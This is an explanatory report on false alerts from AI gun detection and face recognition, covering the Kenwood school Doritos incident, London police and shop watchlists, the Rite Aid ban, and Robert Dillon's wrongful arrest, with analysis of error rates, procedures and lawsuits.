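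The principal missed the cancellation notice. She had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused to enlarge the image. The Inspector General thought that zooming in on a phone screen could make someone overlook the cancellation text. The principal also tried to contact the safety staff. The Baltimore Banner reported that she noticed the cancellation only after police told her they had cleared the school grounds.

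At least six police cars came. The students say officers ordered all four of them to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them, but CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* says that police detained four and searched one. Tsui and Sottile, in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*, quote Allen as wondering, "was I about to die?" As the officers left, one allegedly thanked the boys for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem".

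### Why the cancellation did not stop the response

Three people reviewed the image and reached the right answer within two minutes. But the cancellation went out through Omnilert's system, while the request for police went from the principal to the school officer, then to the local precinct and the patrol cars. Apparently nothing connected the two channels, so whoever sent the cars did not have to check whether the alert was still active.

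No one had to confirm that they had read the cancellation. Eleven minutes passed between the cancellation and the principal's report, which was ample time for a second notice or a phone call. A better design would also have put the word "cancelled" across the image. According to the complaint, the principal went back to the original alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation and took a screenshot for the school officer. She would have seen the word, and it would have appeared in the screenshot she sent.

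The warning became more certain as people passed it on. The principal told the school officer that the object "might not" be a weapon, according to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarises a report by the technology site Ars Technica. The patrol officers responded to "a suspicious person with a weapon". The students also allege that the responding officers had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*.

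One of the police department's sergeants had already helped to cancel the alert, and ten of its members were on the list of recipients. During school hours, the resource officer might have walked over and looked for himself, but it was evening, so he called the precinct.

The principal's decision to act was understandable, because she had a picture of a pupil who seemed to be holding a gun and had not managed to reach the people who were supposed to decide. If the gun had been real, waiting for them could have led to deaths. Sending someone a picture like that "for awareness" gives them a strong reason to act but no instructions on how to do so.

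The school system could send alerts to principals only after its safety staff have validated them. At Kenwood, this would have prevented the police response. But in a real attack, it would delay the alert by up to two minutes, which the principal could use to lock doors. To avoid that delay, the school system could send the alert at once, marked as under review, but it would then need to update the message on her phone when the reviewers decided.

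### The Inspector General's findings

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after receiving complaints that the software was ineffective and targeted students of colour. It published its report in November 2025.

The Inspector General and Omnilert disagree about what set off the alert. Omnilert's spokesman, Blake Mitchell, blamed the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen held it. The Inspector General concluded that the software had reacted to the position, angle and movement of Allen's hand, and had not detected the bag as a threat. In the image, Allen was holding an unidentified item that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, near his hip or pocket. Allen similarly recalled having "two hands and one finger out".

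The remedy depends on the cause. If the bag's colour and the lighting caused the error, Omnilert could train the software on more pictures of shiny packets, but if the hand caused it, a phone or a set of keys could produce the same error. Mitchell said that the image still looks like a gun to most people. Allen said that the image police showed him looked like a bag of crisps. Omnilert has declined to release it, citing its privacy policy, so outsiders cannot judge for themselves.

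The Inspector General found no bias, reasoning that the software detects moving objects and does not use race or gender. This is weak evidence, because face recognition software usually doesn't take race as an input either, yet NIST found large differences between groups in its false match rates. A better test would compare how often the software raises false alerts about Black and white pupils who spend similar amounts of time on camera. The county has thousands of past alerts it could use for this.

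Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that race played a part. He also asked whether the principal would have called for help if the boys had been white, which can't be determined from a finding about the software.

The investigators could not establish who had received training. School officials said they had trained principals in person before switching the system on, but they had no attendance logs. There had been only a few meetings about the alerts and no individual training. UA.News reports the Kenwood principal had received none.

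The Inspector General recommended training school executives and police twice a year, reviewing how many people receive alerts, and using Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. More training would not address another warning from the investigation, reported by WMAR-2 News, that the school system loses control of an alert once police are involved.

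### Whether the system "functioned as intended"

Omnilert told CNN that "the process functioned as intended". The superintendent of schools, Myriam Rogers, also defended the software, saying in CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* that its job was to raise an alert so that people could look. Baltimore County police said their officers had "responded appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time".

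Whether the company's claim is fair depends on where the process ends. Omnilert said its involvement ended when the school system marked the event as resolved, moments after the alert. Up to that point the claim is mostly fair, because the software is meant to flag doubtful objects and the school system's reviewers corrected it. But Omnilert's own staff, who were supposed to catch this kind of mistake, had looked at the image and passed it on as a gun.

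The school system bought the software so that police would come when there was a gun and stay away when there was not. The process failed to serve that purpose. If it was meant to send alarming pictures to 15 people without checking that they had read the correction, the design was at fault.

The police defence has a similar weakness. The patrol officers may have acted reasonably on what they heard over the radio, but their department had failed to give them information it had.

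Omnilert had changed its position by November 2026. In a statement about the lawsuit, it apologised to the four students and said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". It also said that everyone who received the alert had been notified of the cancellation. This is consistent with the principal's account, because the system can send a notice that goes unread.

### How often the detectors are wrong

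Baltimore County staff have received thousands of Omnilert alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Most of the alerts were probably false, as with face recognition watchlists, because real guns in schools are rare. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* concludes from the police-call figure that 99% were false positives, but an alert about a police officer's own pistol would be correct and need no response.

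The low figure also casts doubt on the 90% confidence rating. *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), a press release from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, calls the rating a 90% probability of a gun. If other alerts carry similar ratings and these are true probabilities, about nine alerts in ten should involve a real gun. In the county, the proportion is nearly the reverse. The rating may help to rank images, as a face recognition score does, but a principal could easily mistake it for the probability that a gun is present.

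Lon Engel, one of the students' lawyers, says the county has 12 false positives a day. That is almost 4,400 a year, or about one every two years for each of the 7,000 to 9,500 cameras. If each takes three people two minutes to review, as at Kenwood, the reviews use a little over an hour of staff time a day. Failed cancellations are a more serious problem. If one in a thousand failed, police would respond to about four false alerts a year.

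Few comparable figures exist for other products. New York City published some after testing walk-through weapon scanners made by Evolv in its subway in 2024. In 2,749 scans, the scanners raised 118 false alarms and found 12 knives and no guns, so about 91% of the alarms were false. The same year, the US Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv of misleading customers, including schools, about how well its scanners distinguished weapons from harmless objects. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts.

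Human checking by a vendor has also failed at another school. In December 2025, a Florida middle school locked down after ZeroEyes, a competitor of Omnilert, flagged a pupil's clarinet as a gun.

### A gun that Omnilert missed

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student shot a girl dead in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, and then killed himself. The school's Omnilert system was working that day, but SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief* reports that the software issued no alert before the shooting began. Omnilert says the gunman was not close enough to the cameras for an accurate reading. The software later raised an alarm over the guns of the police who responded.

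Omnilert had advertised that its system could detect firearms "before a shot is fired". The system can do this only if the attacker shows the gun in view of a camera early enough, so it cannot detect a pistol inside a rucksack. On 1 May 2026, a survivor, Antonyous Henin, sued Omnilert and the company that installed the system.

After the Kenwood incident, Omnilert said that it sends anything that could be a firearm for review because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. But a lower threshold may not help detect a gun that is hidden or too far away, so a county could get thousands of false alerts and still miss an attack like the one in Nashville. Making sure that cancellations reach the police would not cause the software to miss any guns.

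### Retraining and the lawsuit

The school system accepted the Inspector General's recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators and its police partners in November 2025. It told principals to take concerns directly to senior safety or school executives, and the police reminded school officers of the procedure for evenings. These measures rely on people remembering the rules when they think a pupil has a gun.

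The four students filed *Allen v. Omnilert* in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County on 17 November 2026. They are suing the company, the county, the school board, and individual school and police officials for false arrest, false imprisonment, unreasonable search and seizure, and negligence. They allege that school officials used the software with "no standards or protocols" against false alerts (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). The school system and the police have declined to comment, and the court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

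The students want damages and an order barring the county from using Omnilert or similar software until it has adequate procedures for checking alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff. *Omnilert*, a web page about the case by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, proposes some procedures. The dispatch system would log cancellations automatically. Dispatchers would check an alert's status before sending anyone, and would tell officers when a call had started with an AI alert. Nobody could override a cancellation unless the designated reviewers agreed. Unlike retraining, these changes would have given the police two more chances to stop the response at Kenwood.

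The officers plainly detained the boys, so the dispute is over whether the officers had good enough grounds to do so. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the US Supreme Court held that an anonymous tip about a young man with a gun did not justify stopping and searching him. The Kenwood report was more reliable than an anonymous tip because it came from a known principal through a police officer. The Supreme Court also suggested that weaker grounds might be enough in a school. But a stop based on a colleague's report is generally lawful only if someone behind the report had good grounds. The students can argue that no such grounds remained once a police sergeant had helped cancel the alert.

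The case for detaining Allen's three friends is even weaker. The software had flagged an object in one boy's hand, and under *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), being near a suspect is not enough to justify a search. The county may argue that officers looking for a gun have to control everyone within reach of it, and courts allow them some latitude to do so.

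## Face recognition watchlists in streets and shops

Unlike Omnilert's software, which looks for guns, live face recognition looks for particular people by comparing the face of everyone who passes a camera with a watchlist. British police use it to find suspects and missing people, and some British shops use it to keep out people staff have accused of theft or violence.

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) has used face recognition since 2016 and makes far more arrests with it than any other British force. Parliament has passed no law specifically about it, so the Met follows its own policy, which it rewrote in September 2024.

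### From the watchlist to the stop

In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, High Court judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) explain that the Met's policy allows it to use the cameras only to police a "hotspot", to protect a large event or vital infrastructure, or when it has specific intelligence that someone it is looking for will be there. A hotspot is usually an area 300 to 500 metres across where crime is in the top quarter for that part of London.

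Officers build a watchlist for each deployment from photographs the police already hold. A list for a crime hotspot can include people suspected of the kinds of crime common in the area, suspects in serious crimes anywhere and people wanted by the courts. It can also include people subject to certain court orders, even if they are complying with them. In 2026 most lists have held between 17,000 and 19,000 faces.

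On the day of a deployment, officers usually park a van fitted with cameras and put up signs. The software raises an alert when a passer-by's similarity score reaches the threshold, currently 0.64. It blurs every other face on the operator's screen and immediately deletes those people's biometric data. The Met deletes the watchlist within 24 hours and ordinary video within 31 days.

After an alert, trained officers compare the two images and decide whether to approach the person. Under the policy, they must not treat a stop as automatic, but should generally speak to the person if the match looks plausible. They also may not arrest, search or detain anyone on the basis of an alert alone.

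### Two error rates

The table compares the Met's latest figures, for January to August 2026, with those from its last annual report and from a trial at London railway stations. The 2026 figures are totals from the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a log with one row for each deployment. The annual figures come from Jacques (2025), *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*, and the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, and the railway figures come from Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*.

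| Force and period | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | Share of alerts that were false | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | about 1 in 300,000 | 0.5% | 962 |
| Met, January to August 2026 | about 4.0 million | 2,372 | 13 | about 1 in 310,000 | 0.5% | 1,230 |
| British Transport Police, February to July 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | about 1 in 500,000 | 100% | 0 |

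The railway trial had the lowest error rate per face scanned of the three, but its only alert was wrong. This is because the share of alerts that are correct also depends on how many people on the watchlist walk past the cameras. About one face in 1,700 produced a correct alert in the Met's 2026 deployments, while the railway cameras scanned half a million faces without a correct alert.

Police quote errors as a share of all faces scanned. In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, the Commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, said that more than three million faces had passed the cameras in 2025 with just 12 false alerts, a rate that reassures passers-by. Critics have preferred to cite the share of alerts that were wrong, which used to be very high. In 2018 campaigners calculated that 98% of the Met's matches up to then had been false.

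The second figure is now half a per cent, which is also favourable to the police. The Met lists nearly 40 other alerts from January to August 2026 as true but "unconfirmed", which presumably means officers never established who the person was. Even if all of those were false, about 98% of alerts would have been right.

The improvement is recent. Between January and early September 2024, one in every 33,435 faces scanned set off a false alert, and 2.1% of alerts were wrong. The Met raised its match threshold from 0.60 to 0.64 in two steps that July, which probably explains much of the change. The deployment log does not show how many more listed people the cameras missed as a result.

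Officers' checks of the images have stopped fewer false alerts than one might hope. Of 12 false alerts between January and 10 October 2025, officers approached the person in eight and made no contact in four. The earlier worked example assumed that a reviewer would reject 80% of false alerts. Here officers rejected at most a third, although 12 cases are too few for a firm estimate.

Critics now focus more on what happens after correct alerts. Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group, objected that most of the people flagged in the annual report were not wanted for arrest. In the 2026 log, slightly more than half of alerts were followed by an arrest, but the share varied widely. At Tooting Broadway on 26 March, 15 correct alerts led to two arrests, one other outcome and no action in the remaining 12 cases. Some of those 12 people may have been complying with a court order when police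 stopped them to check.

### The stop of Shaun Thompson

On 23 February 2024 Shaun Thompson walked past the Metropolitan Police's cameras near London Bridge station. He had just finished a shift with Street Fathers, a volunteer group that tries to keep teenagers away from knife crime. Officers told him he was a wanted man. When he asked what for, they replied, "that's what we're here to find out", according to *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute* (Ball, 2026).

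The police had stopped Thompson, but the face on the watchlist was his brother's. A court had issued a warrant for the brother's arrest for breaking bail after he was accused of seriously injuring Thompson.

The officers held Thompson for almost 30 minutes, according to Big Brother Watch's *Met police face major legal challenge over use of live facial recognition*. He showed them several identity documents, while they repeatedly demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him. In Big Brother Watch's *Responding to today’s judgment*, Thompson said that his bank cards and passport had not convinced them. The passport was a photograph on his phone. Holgate and Farbey record that it did allow the officers to confirm his identity, and that they let him go after checking the police computer's information about his brother.

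The judges also record that the officers doubted whether he was the man on the list, but do not explain why they carried on. One possible reason is that his documents, unlike a fingerprint, were weak evidence that he was not his wanted brother. A wanted man could be carrying his brother's bank cards, and the face in the passport was very like the one the police were looking for.

The officers needed legal grounds to insist on taking Thompson's fingerprints. Section 61 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 lets police take fingerprints in the street from someone they reasonably suspect of an offence, if they cannot establish the person's name or have good reason to doubt the name given. Their reason to suspect Thompson of an offence grew weaker the more they doubted the face recognition match.

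The Metropolitan Police says in *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* that no false alert has ever led to an arrest. Thompson's case fits that claim because police detained him but did not arrest him. He told the court he was afraid it would happen again. His fear is reasonable, since the resemblance to his brother that caused the alert would cause another whenever his brother was on the watchlist.

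### The court challenge

Thompson sued in May 2024 with Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, who had witnessed the stop. The Met asked for time to review its policy and published the new one that September. In December it agreed to pay Thompson a settlement, and the claimants dropped the part of the case about his stop. As a result, no court has ruled on whether the officers treated him lawfully.

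The claimants still challenged the new policy under the European Convention on Human Rights. They accepted that police could use the technology in principle, but argued that the policy gave officers too much freedom to choose where to use it, and so did not count as proper law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal had upheld a similar complaint by Ed Bridges against South Wales Police, because that force had no clear rules on whom it could put on a watchlist or where it could place the cameras.

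The claimants' expert, a professor of operational research, calculated that 62% of London lay in a crime hotspot or on an access route to one. The Met said hotspots covered 25% of London, and the parts of them where it could physically deploy cameras covered 7.6%. The judges declined to admit the professor's reports. They thought the share of London that the policy covered did not show whether officers were choosing sites arbitrarily.

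The High Court dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026, finding that the rules on why, where and against whom the Met may use the cameras were clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. The court's *Press Summary* (2026) notes that the claimants had not argued that the policy was disproportionate, or that it breached the police's duty to consider equality. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) also stresses how much this narrow challenge left undecided. Thompson said on the day of the judgment that he would appeal.

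### Shops that use Facewatch

Shops can put people on a watchlist on much weaker grounds than a court needs to issue a warrant. Facewatch, a British company, lets retailers report people they suspect of theft or violence, and alerts subscribing shops when one of them walks in. People can be listed without having been charged with a crime. A shop doesn't need a charge to ask them to leave either, so it can act on a mistake without having to justify a detention.

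Some mistakes begin when the system matches a shopper to the wrong person. In 2024 a woman who gave her name only as Sara went into a Home Bargains shop for chocolate, and within a minute a member of staff called her a thief. Staff searched her bag, led her out and told her that every shop using Facewatch's system had banned her. Facewatch later admitted an error. A higher threshold for declaring a match or a more careful look at the two pictures might have prevented the mistake.

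In other cases the software correctly recognises someone who should not be on the watchlist. Danielle Horan had to leave two Home Bargains shops in Greater Manchester in 2025 because she had been accused of stealing toilet rolls that she had paid for. Somebody should have checked the accusation against the till records before adding her face to the list. More accurate face recognition would not have helped her, because the software had already identified her correctly.

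Staff can also approach the wrong person after a correct alert. This apparently happened to Warren Rajah at a Sainsbury's in Elephant and Castle, south London, in early 2026. Digital Watch's *Sainsbury’s ejects shopper after facial recognition misidentification* says staff misinterpreted an alert about an offender and escorted Rajah out. Facewatch had no alert or record for him. Sainsbury's said the technology was not at fault and staff had approached the wrong man.

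Facewatch went further, saying in GB News' *Sainsbury's shopper wrongly kicked out of store* that its system "did not play any part" in staff approaching him. That is hard to reconcile with the report that staff misread an alert. The software may have identified the other customer correctly, but its alert prompted staff to look for someone to eject. A retailer could reduce such errors by requiring staff to compare the picture with the customer before they speak.

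Rajah then had to prove his identity to Facewatch so that it could confirm he was not in its database. "Why should I be proving I am innocent to them?" he asked, according to Eastern Eye, a British Asian newspaper. Sainsbury's apologised and offered him a £75 voucher.

In August 2026 it happened again at the chain's Dulwich store, a few miles away. Security staff told Matt Arnold, who was at a self-service till, that they could not serve him because of an incident earlier in the week. They asked him to leave and told him to contact Facewatch. Sainsbury's paused the cameras while it investigated, according to Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s pauses AI facial recognition cameras after shopper wrongly ejected*. Early reports did not establish whether the face match, the watchlist or the staff were to blame.

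Sainsbury's has defended the system by citing an accuracy rate of 99.98%, and says that trained staff review all matches, according to Retail Gazette's *Shoppers wrongly accused of theft by facial recognition systems* (2026). The rate is hard to interpret unless we know what it is a percentage of. If 0.02% of shoppers set off a false alert, a store with 20,000 visits a week would have about four false alerts a week. If 0.02% of alerts are false, the same store might go years without one. Horan's and Rajah's cases would not count as errors under either measure, because the software did not misidentify them.

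### The Rite Aid ban

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid had most of these problems. It used face recognition in hundreds of shops from October 2012 to July 2020, according to WHYY's *Rite Aid banned from facial recognition tech use for 5 years*. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, accused it of failing to take reasonable steps to protect its customers.

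The FTC said that Rite Aid employees acting on false alerts followed customers around the shops, searched them, ordered them to leave and called the police. Those searched included an 11-year-old girl. Rite Aid did not tell customers about the system and discouraged staff from mentioning it, so customers had no way to know that a computer alert had led to the accusation.

Many errors began with the watchlist, which Rite Aid had filled with tens of thousands of low-quality images from sources such as security footage and social media, according to VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years*. The system produced thousands of false matches, some with suspects recorded thousands of miles away. An employee who knew the suspect was last seen across the country would have had good reason to doubt the alert.

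The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security for five years. The company disputed the allegations and said the system was a pilot in a limited number of shops, which it had ended before the investigation began. It closed its last shops in 2025, about three years before the ban was due to end.

### Evidence that the cameras work

The Met's best argument for live facial recognition is the arrests it has made with it. More than a quarter of the 962 arrests in its last annual report were for violence against women and girls, including rape and strangulation, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). By then, the technology had led to more than 1,400 arrests, and over 1,000 of those people had been charged or cautioned. Officers would have found some of them anyway, but perhaps months later.

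The Met also mounted fixed cameras on street furniture at both ends of Croydon's high street. Between October 2025 and March 2026 they led to 173 arrests in about 100 hours of use, or one every 35 minutes. The railway trial took nearly 100 hours of police time and cost more than £320,000, but no alert led to an arrest. The technology's results evidently depend on using it in places where people on the watchlist go.

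Crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5% during the pilot. This is weaker evidence than the arrests, because crime can fall for many reasons and extra officers were on the street whenever the cameras were running. A comparison with similar high streets would help. In the report *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, London Assembly member Garbett (2026) criticises the Met for not publishing the costs and calls on it to stop using the technology.

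For shops, the right measure of face recognition is whether it keeps offenders out, not how many arrests it leads to. Fraser Sampson, a former British surveillance camera commissioner who is now a director of Facewatch, told the news organisation Liberty Investigates that retailers succeed when they keep offenders out, Biometric Update reported. The best test of this was in New Zealand, where the supermarket group Foodstuffs North Island tried face recognition in 25 shops in 2024 and compared them with others. The evaluators estimated that it reduced serious harmful behaviour by 16%, a benefit that matters to shop workers who face assaults. But the system depended heavily on staff, who confirmed 1,208 of its 1,742 alerts and rejected or left unresolved the rest, nearly a third.

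### Race

Eight of the ten people in the Met's annual count of false alerts were Black. The force told the BBC that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on what share of passers-by were Black. If half were, and false alerts happened at random, eight or more of the ten people would be Black about 5% of the time. If 13.5% were, matching the Black share of London's population, this would happen about four times in a million.

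The true share near the cameras is probably in between, since the Met does not deploy them evenly across London. If the watchlist contains many young Black men, a young Black passer-by has more chances to resemble somebody on it, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. SW Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports that the system still flags Black Londoners disproportionately, though correct alerts can also fall disproportionately on them.

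In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory tested the Met's system on footage from real deployments and found no statistically significant differences by race or gender. The Home Office has acknowledged that face recognition is more likely to misidentify Black and Asian people than white people, and women than men, but the results vary by product. *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*, published by Biometric Update, says that software from NEC and Idemia did better in the laboratory's tests, while an older Cognitec product showed disproportionate gaps. Essex Police paused its live cameras because of this risk, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), published by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator.

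### Nobody to appeal to

None of the people wrongly stopped or ejected had anyone on the spot who could overrule the decision. Thompson could only keep showing documents to the officers who doubted him. Rajah asked what would have happened if he had told staff to call the police, and what rights he had. A shopper can use data protection law to demand her records and have them corrected, but the company normally has a month to reply. If staff made the error, the company may have no record to correct.

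In November 2026 the Home Office announced plans for a law on police face recognition. An independent body could pause a force's deployments, and police would need evidence from independent tests that their software was not biased. These measures would mainly address faults in the software and in the choice of sites. They would not help someone in Thompson's position end a stop sooner. They are also aimed at law enforcement, so shops would remain under the existing rules.

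The police also want to share more entries. Ben Russell, the national policing lead for face recognition, called for a national watchlist of serious offenders in LBC's *Top Met cop says national facial recognition 'watchlist' would be vital*. He gave the example of a football match between London and Manchester teams, where officers with only London's list would miss people wanted in Manchester. With a shared list, officers would catch more of them, but a wrong entry would also spread from one city to another, much as a false accusation over toilet rolls followed Horan from one shop to another.

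## Arrests after a false face match: the case of Robert Dillon

Police also use face recognition after a crime, to compare a face in a recording with millions of stored mugshots and driving licence photos. Unlike someone stopped near a live camera, a person on the resulting list of lookalikes may be hundreds of miles away and not know about the search until an officer comes to the door.

Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida, spent a night in jail after a false face match. Police accused him of trying to lure a girl under 12 out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. On 10 June 2026 he sued the police with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

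The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed that July, is the fullest account of the case, but it gives only Dillon's side. His lawyers make many of the allegations "upon information and belief", which means they expect to prove them but have not yet done so.

### A photograph of a screen

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in the restaurant twice asked the girl to leave with him. She refused and called her mother, and he left. The next day an officer viewed the security footage and took two pictures with his phone, apparently of the computer screen. They show the man's face at low resolution, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera.

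The lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, sent images of the man to nearby police forces. Dillon's lawyers believe these were the phone pictures, although O'Connell had the footage itself. Sergeant James Walters of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the images through face recognition software and emailed O'Connell on 15 December. O'Connell's notes record "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon.

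It is no longer clear which software Walters used. ACLU of Florida's original *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) names FACES, a system that the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office runs for police across Florida. FACES held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. The amended complaint drops the Pinellas sheriff from the lawsuit and mentions only "an FRT database", without explaining the change.

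Walters had the first chance to stop the error. Federal forensic guidance is that face recognition typically works better with 64 to 128 pixels between the centres of the eyes, and may need more when conditions are poor. He could have rejected the pictures and asked for a still from the video. He could also have told O'Connell how many faces the search returned and what they scored. A score of 93 is much weaker evidence of a match if other people scored 92 and 91. According to the ACLU, he did neither, and did not warn that the result was only a lead.

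### What 93% means

A "93% match" is a similarity score, not a 93% chance that the software has found the right person. That chance depends on how many strangers would score as highly and on whether the culprit is in the database.

Suppose the database holds *N* images and a stranger's image has a probability *f* of scoring 93 or more. Let *c* be the probability that the culprit is in the database and scores that highly. Over many similar searches, the share of high-scoring faces that belong to the culprit is about

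*c* / (*c* + *Nf*).

With a database of 38.5 million images and *c* at 0.5, the share of faces scoring 93 or more that are the right person depends on *f*. If one stranger in 100 million scores that high, *Nf* is about 0.39 and the share is 56%. If one stranger in a million does, *Nf* is 38.5 and the share is about 1%. O'Connell did not know *f*, and a supplier's figure for good photographs would not have applied to a picture of a screen.

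### The investigator's checks

O'Connell phoned Dillon the day he received the result. Dillon recalls telling him that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, apart from passing its exit on the highway, and that skin cancer had left him with a scar from his hairline to his nose. O'Connell replied, "I'm convinced it's you." Dillon then phoned the police in Fort Myers and Jacksonville Beach, and staff at both told him O'Connell's call sounded like a hoax or a scam. He heard nothing more for eight months.

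The best evidence was probably at the restaurant. Its manager had told O'Connell that the suspect was a regular customer she had seen several times. The footage showed him picking up food without ordering at the counter, so he had probably ordered online or through an app. The order record might have led police to a phone number or bank card, and footage of his earlier visits might have shown his face more clearly. Dillon's lawyers believe O'Connell looked for neither the order record nor the earlier footage.

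In January 2024 O'Connell asked for number plate records. No plate reader in Duval County, which includes Jacksonville Beach, had recorded either of Dillon's vehicles from the day before the incident to the day after. This gave O'Connell another reason to doubt the match, although Dillon could have travelled in another car.

### A line-up built around a lookalike

On 10 January another officer showed the manager six photographs, first one at a time and then all together. One showed Dillon and the other five showed "fillers", people police know to be innocent. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure.

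Police usually choose lineup fillers who resemble their suspect. The software had selected Dillon from a huge number of faces because he resembled the man in the restaurant. Since the fillers were matched to Dillon, they probably looked less like that man than Dillon did, so even a careful witness would tend to pick Dillon, whether or not he was guilty.

The value of a line-up depends on how much more often witnesses pick a guilty suspect than an innocent one. If witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time, being picked multiplies the odds of guilt by six, which would raise a 56% chance of guilt to 89%. But if they pick an innocent lookalike 50% of the time, being picked multiplies the odds by only 1.2, and the 56% chance would rise to 61%.

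The manager's confidence does not solve this problem. In the line-up experiment by Argueta and colleagues, participants were more confident in the wrong face when the lookalike came from a larger database. According to the ACLU, witnesses picked the innocent lookalike from a set of photographs in more than half of the known American cases.

The manager had seen the man several times, so her choice of photograph deserved more weight than that of someone who had glimpsed him once. But if he was a regular customer, he was very unlikely to live in Fort Myers. O'Connell relied on her choice and disregarded what she had told him about the man's visits. Nobody showed the photographs to the girl, who had spoken to the man.

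Police said that two witnesses had identified Dillon, according to Biometric Update, but the complaint mentions only the manager. A second witness shown the same six photographs would have seen the same lookalike, so a second identification would not have been independent of the software either.

### What the judge read

The case records show no further work by O'Connell from 19 January until 31 July 2024, when he sent a warrant request to the State Attorney's Office, the local prosecutors. A judge signed the warrant the next day. The table compares what police knew with what the ACLU alleges O'Connell told the judge.

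| What police knew | What the application contained |
|---|---|
| The suspect was a regular customer, and Dillon lived more than 300 miles away | Neither fact |
| Dillon had denied the offence, said he had never visited the city and described his scar | No mention of the phone call |
| Plate readers had not recorded his vehicles in the county | No mention of the search |
| The image was of poor quality | "a 93% match on facial features" |
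| Under the department's policy, face recognition results were "strictly investigative leads" | No such warning |
| The manager had also seen all six photographs together | A description of the line-up as "sequential" |
| The manager had been busy and had not seen or heard everything | A statement that her description of the suspect was similar to the girl's |

The manager witnessed part of the encounter, so Dillon's lawyers exaggerate slightly when they say she did not witness it. According to her recorded words, she did not see or hear all the suspect's statements but had "a weird feeling" about how he dealt with the girl.

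O'Connell also told the judge that the manager had picked the same man the software had identified, which made one piece of evidence look like two. The prosecutors or the judge could have asked what 93% meant, or where Dillon lived and how he came to be in Jacksonville Beach. But a judge considering a warrant usually hears only from the police and has little chance of noticing a fact an officer has left out.

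Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978) and later cases, a US court can correct an officer's deliberate or reckless misstatements in a warrant application, add what the officer left out, and ask whether the corrected application would still show probable cause. Dillon's claim against O'Connell depends largely on that question. His claim against Walters concerns how Walters reported the match.

A sheriff's deputy arrested Dillon at his home on 26 August 2024. When Dillon protested, the deputy said, "This isn't our investigation, it's all Jacksonville." Dillon got out the next day by paying $1,500 in cash and pledging the title to his truck. He sent prosecutors text messages showing that he had spent the day of the incident at work as usual, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. O'Connell could have asked for those messages in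 the first phone call. After receiving the messages, prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October, 59 days after the arrest.

### Other wrongful arrests

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Facial recognition software had matched a blurry security image to his old driving licence photo, and a security contractor who had only watched the footage picked him from a line-up. He spent about 30 hours in custody.

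Randal Reid was arrested in Georgia in November 2022 on a warrant from Louisiana, a state he had never visited. The judge could not have questioned the face match, because the detective's sworn statement attributed the identification to "a credible source" and did not mention software. Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail after police in Maryland sought her arrest in 2021.

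In England police can arrest on reasonable suspicion without going to a judge. In January 2026 officers arrested Alvi Choudhury at his home in Southampton after face-matching software linked him to footage of a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city he had never visited. They held him for nearly ten hours. Thames Valley Police said its officers had also compared him with the footage by eye. Like the manager in Jacksonville Beach, those officers were looking at someone the software had selected because he resembled the suspect.

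The ACLU keeps the best-known count of American cases, which stood at 15 people in June 2026, according to its *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). Dillon's lawyers put the figure at more than two dozen since 2019, according to the Jacksonville broadcaster News4JAX (2026). The reason for the difference is unclear.

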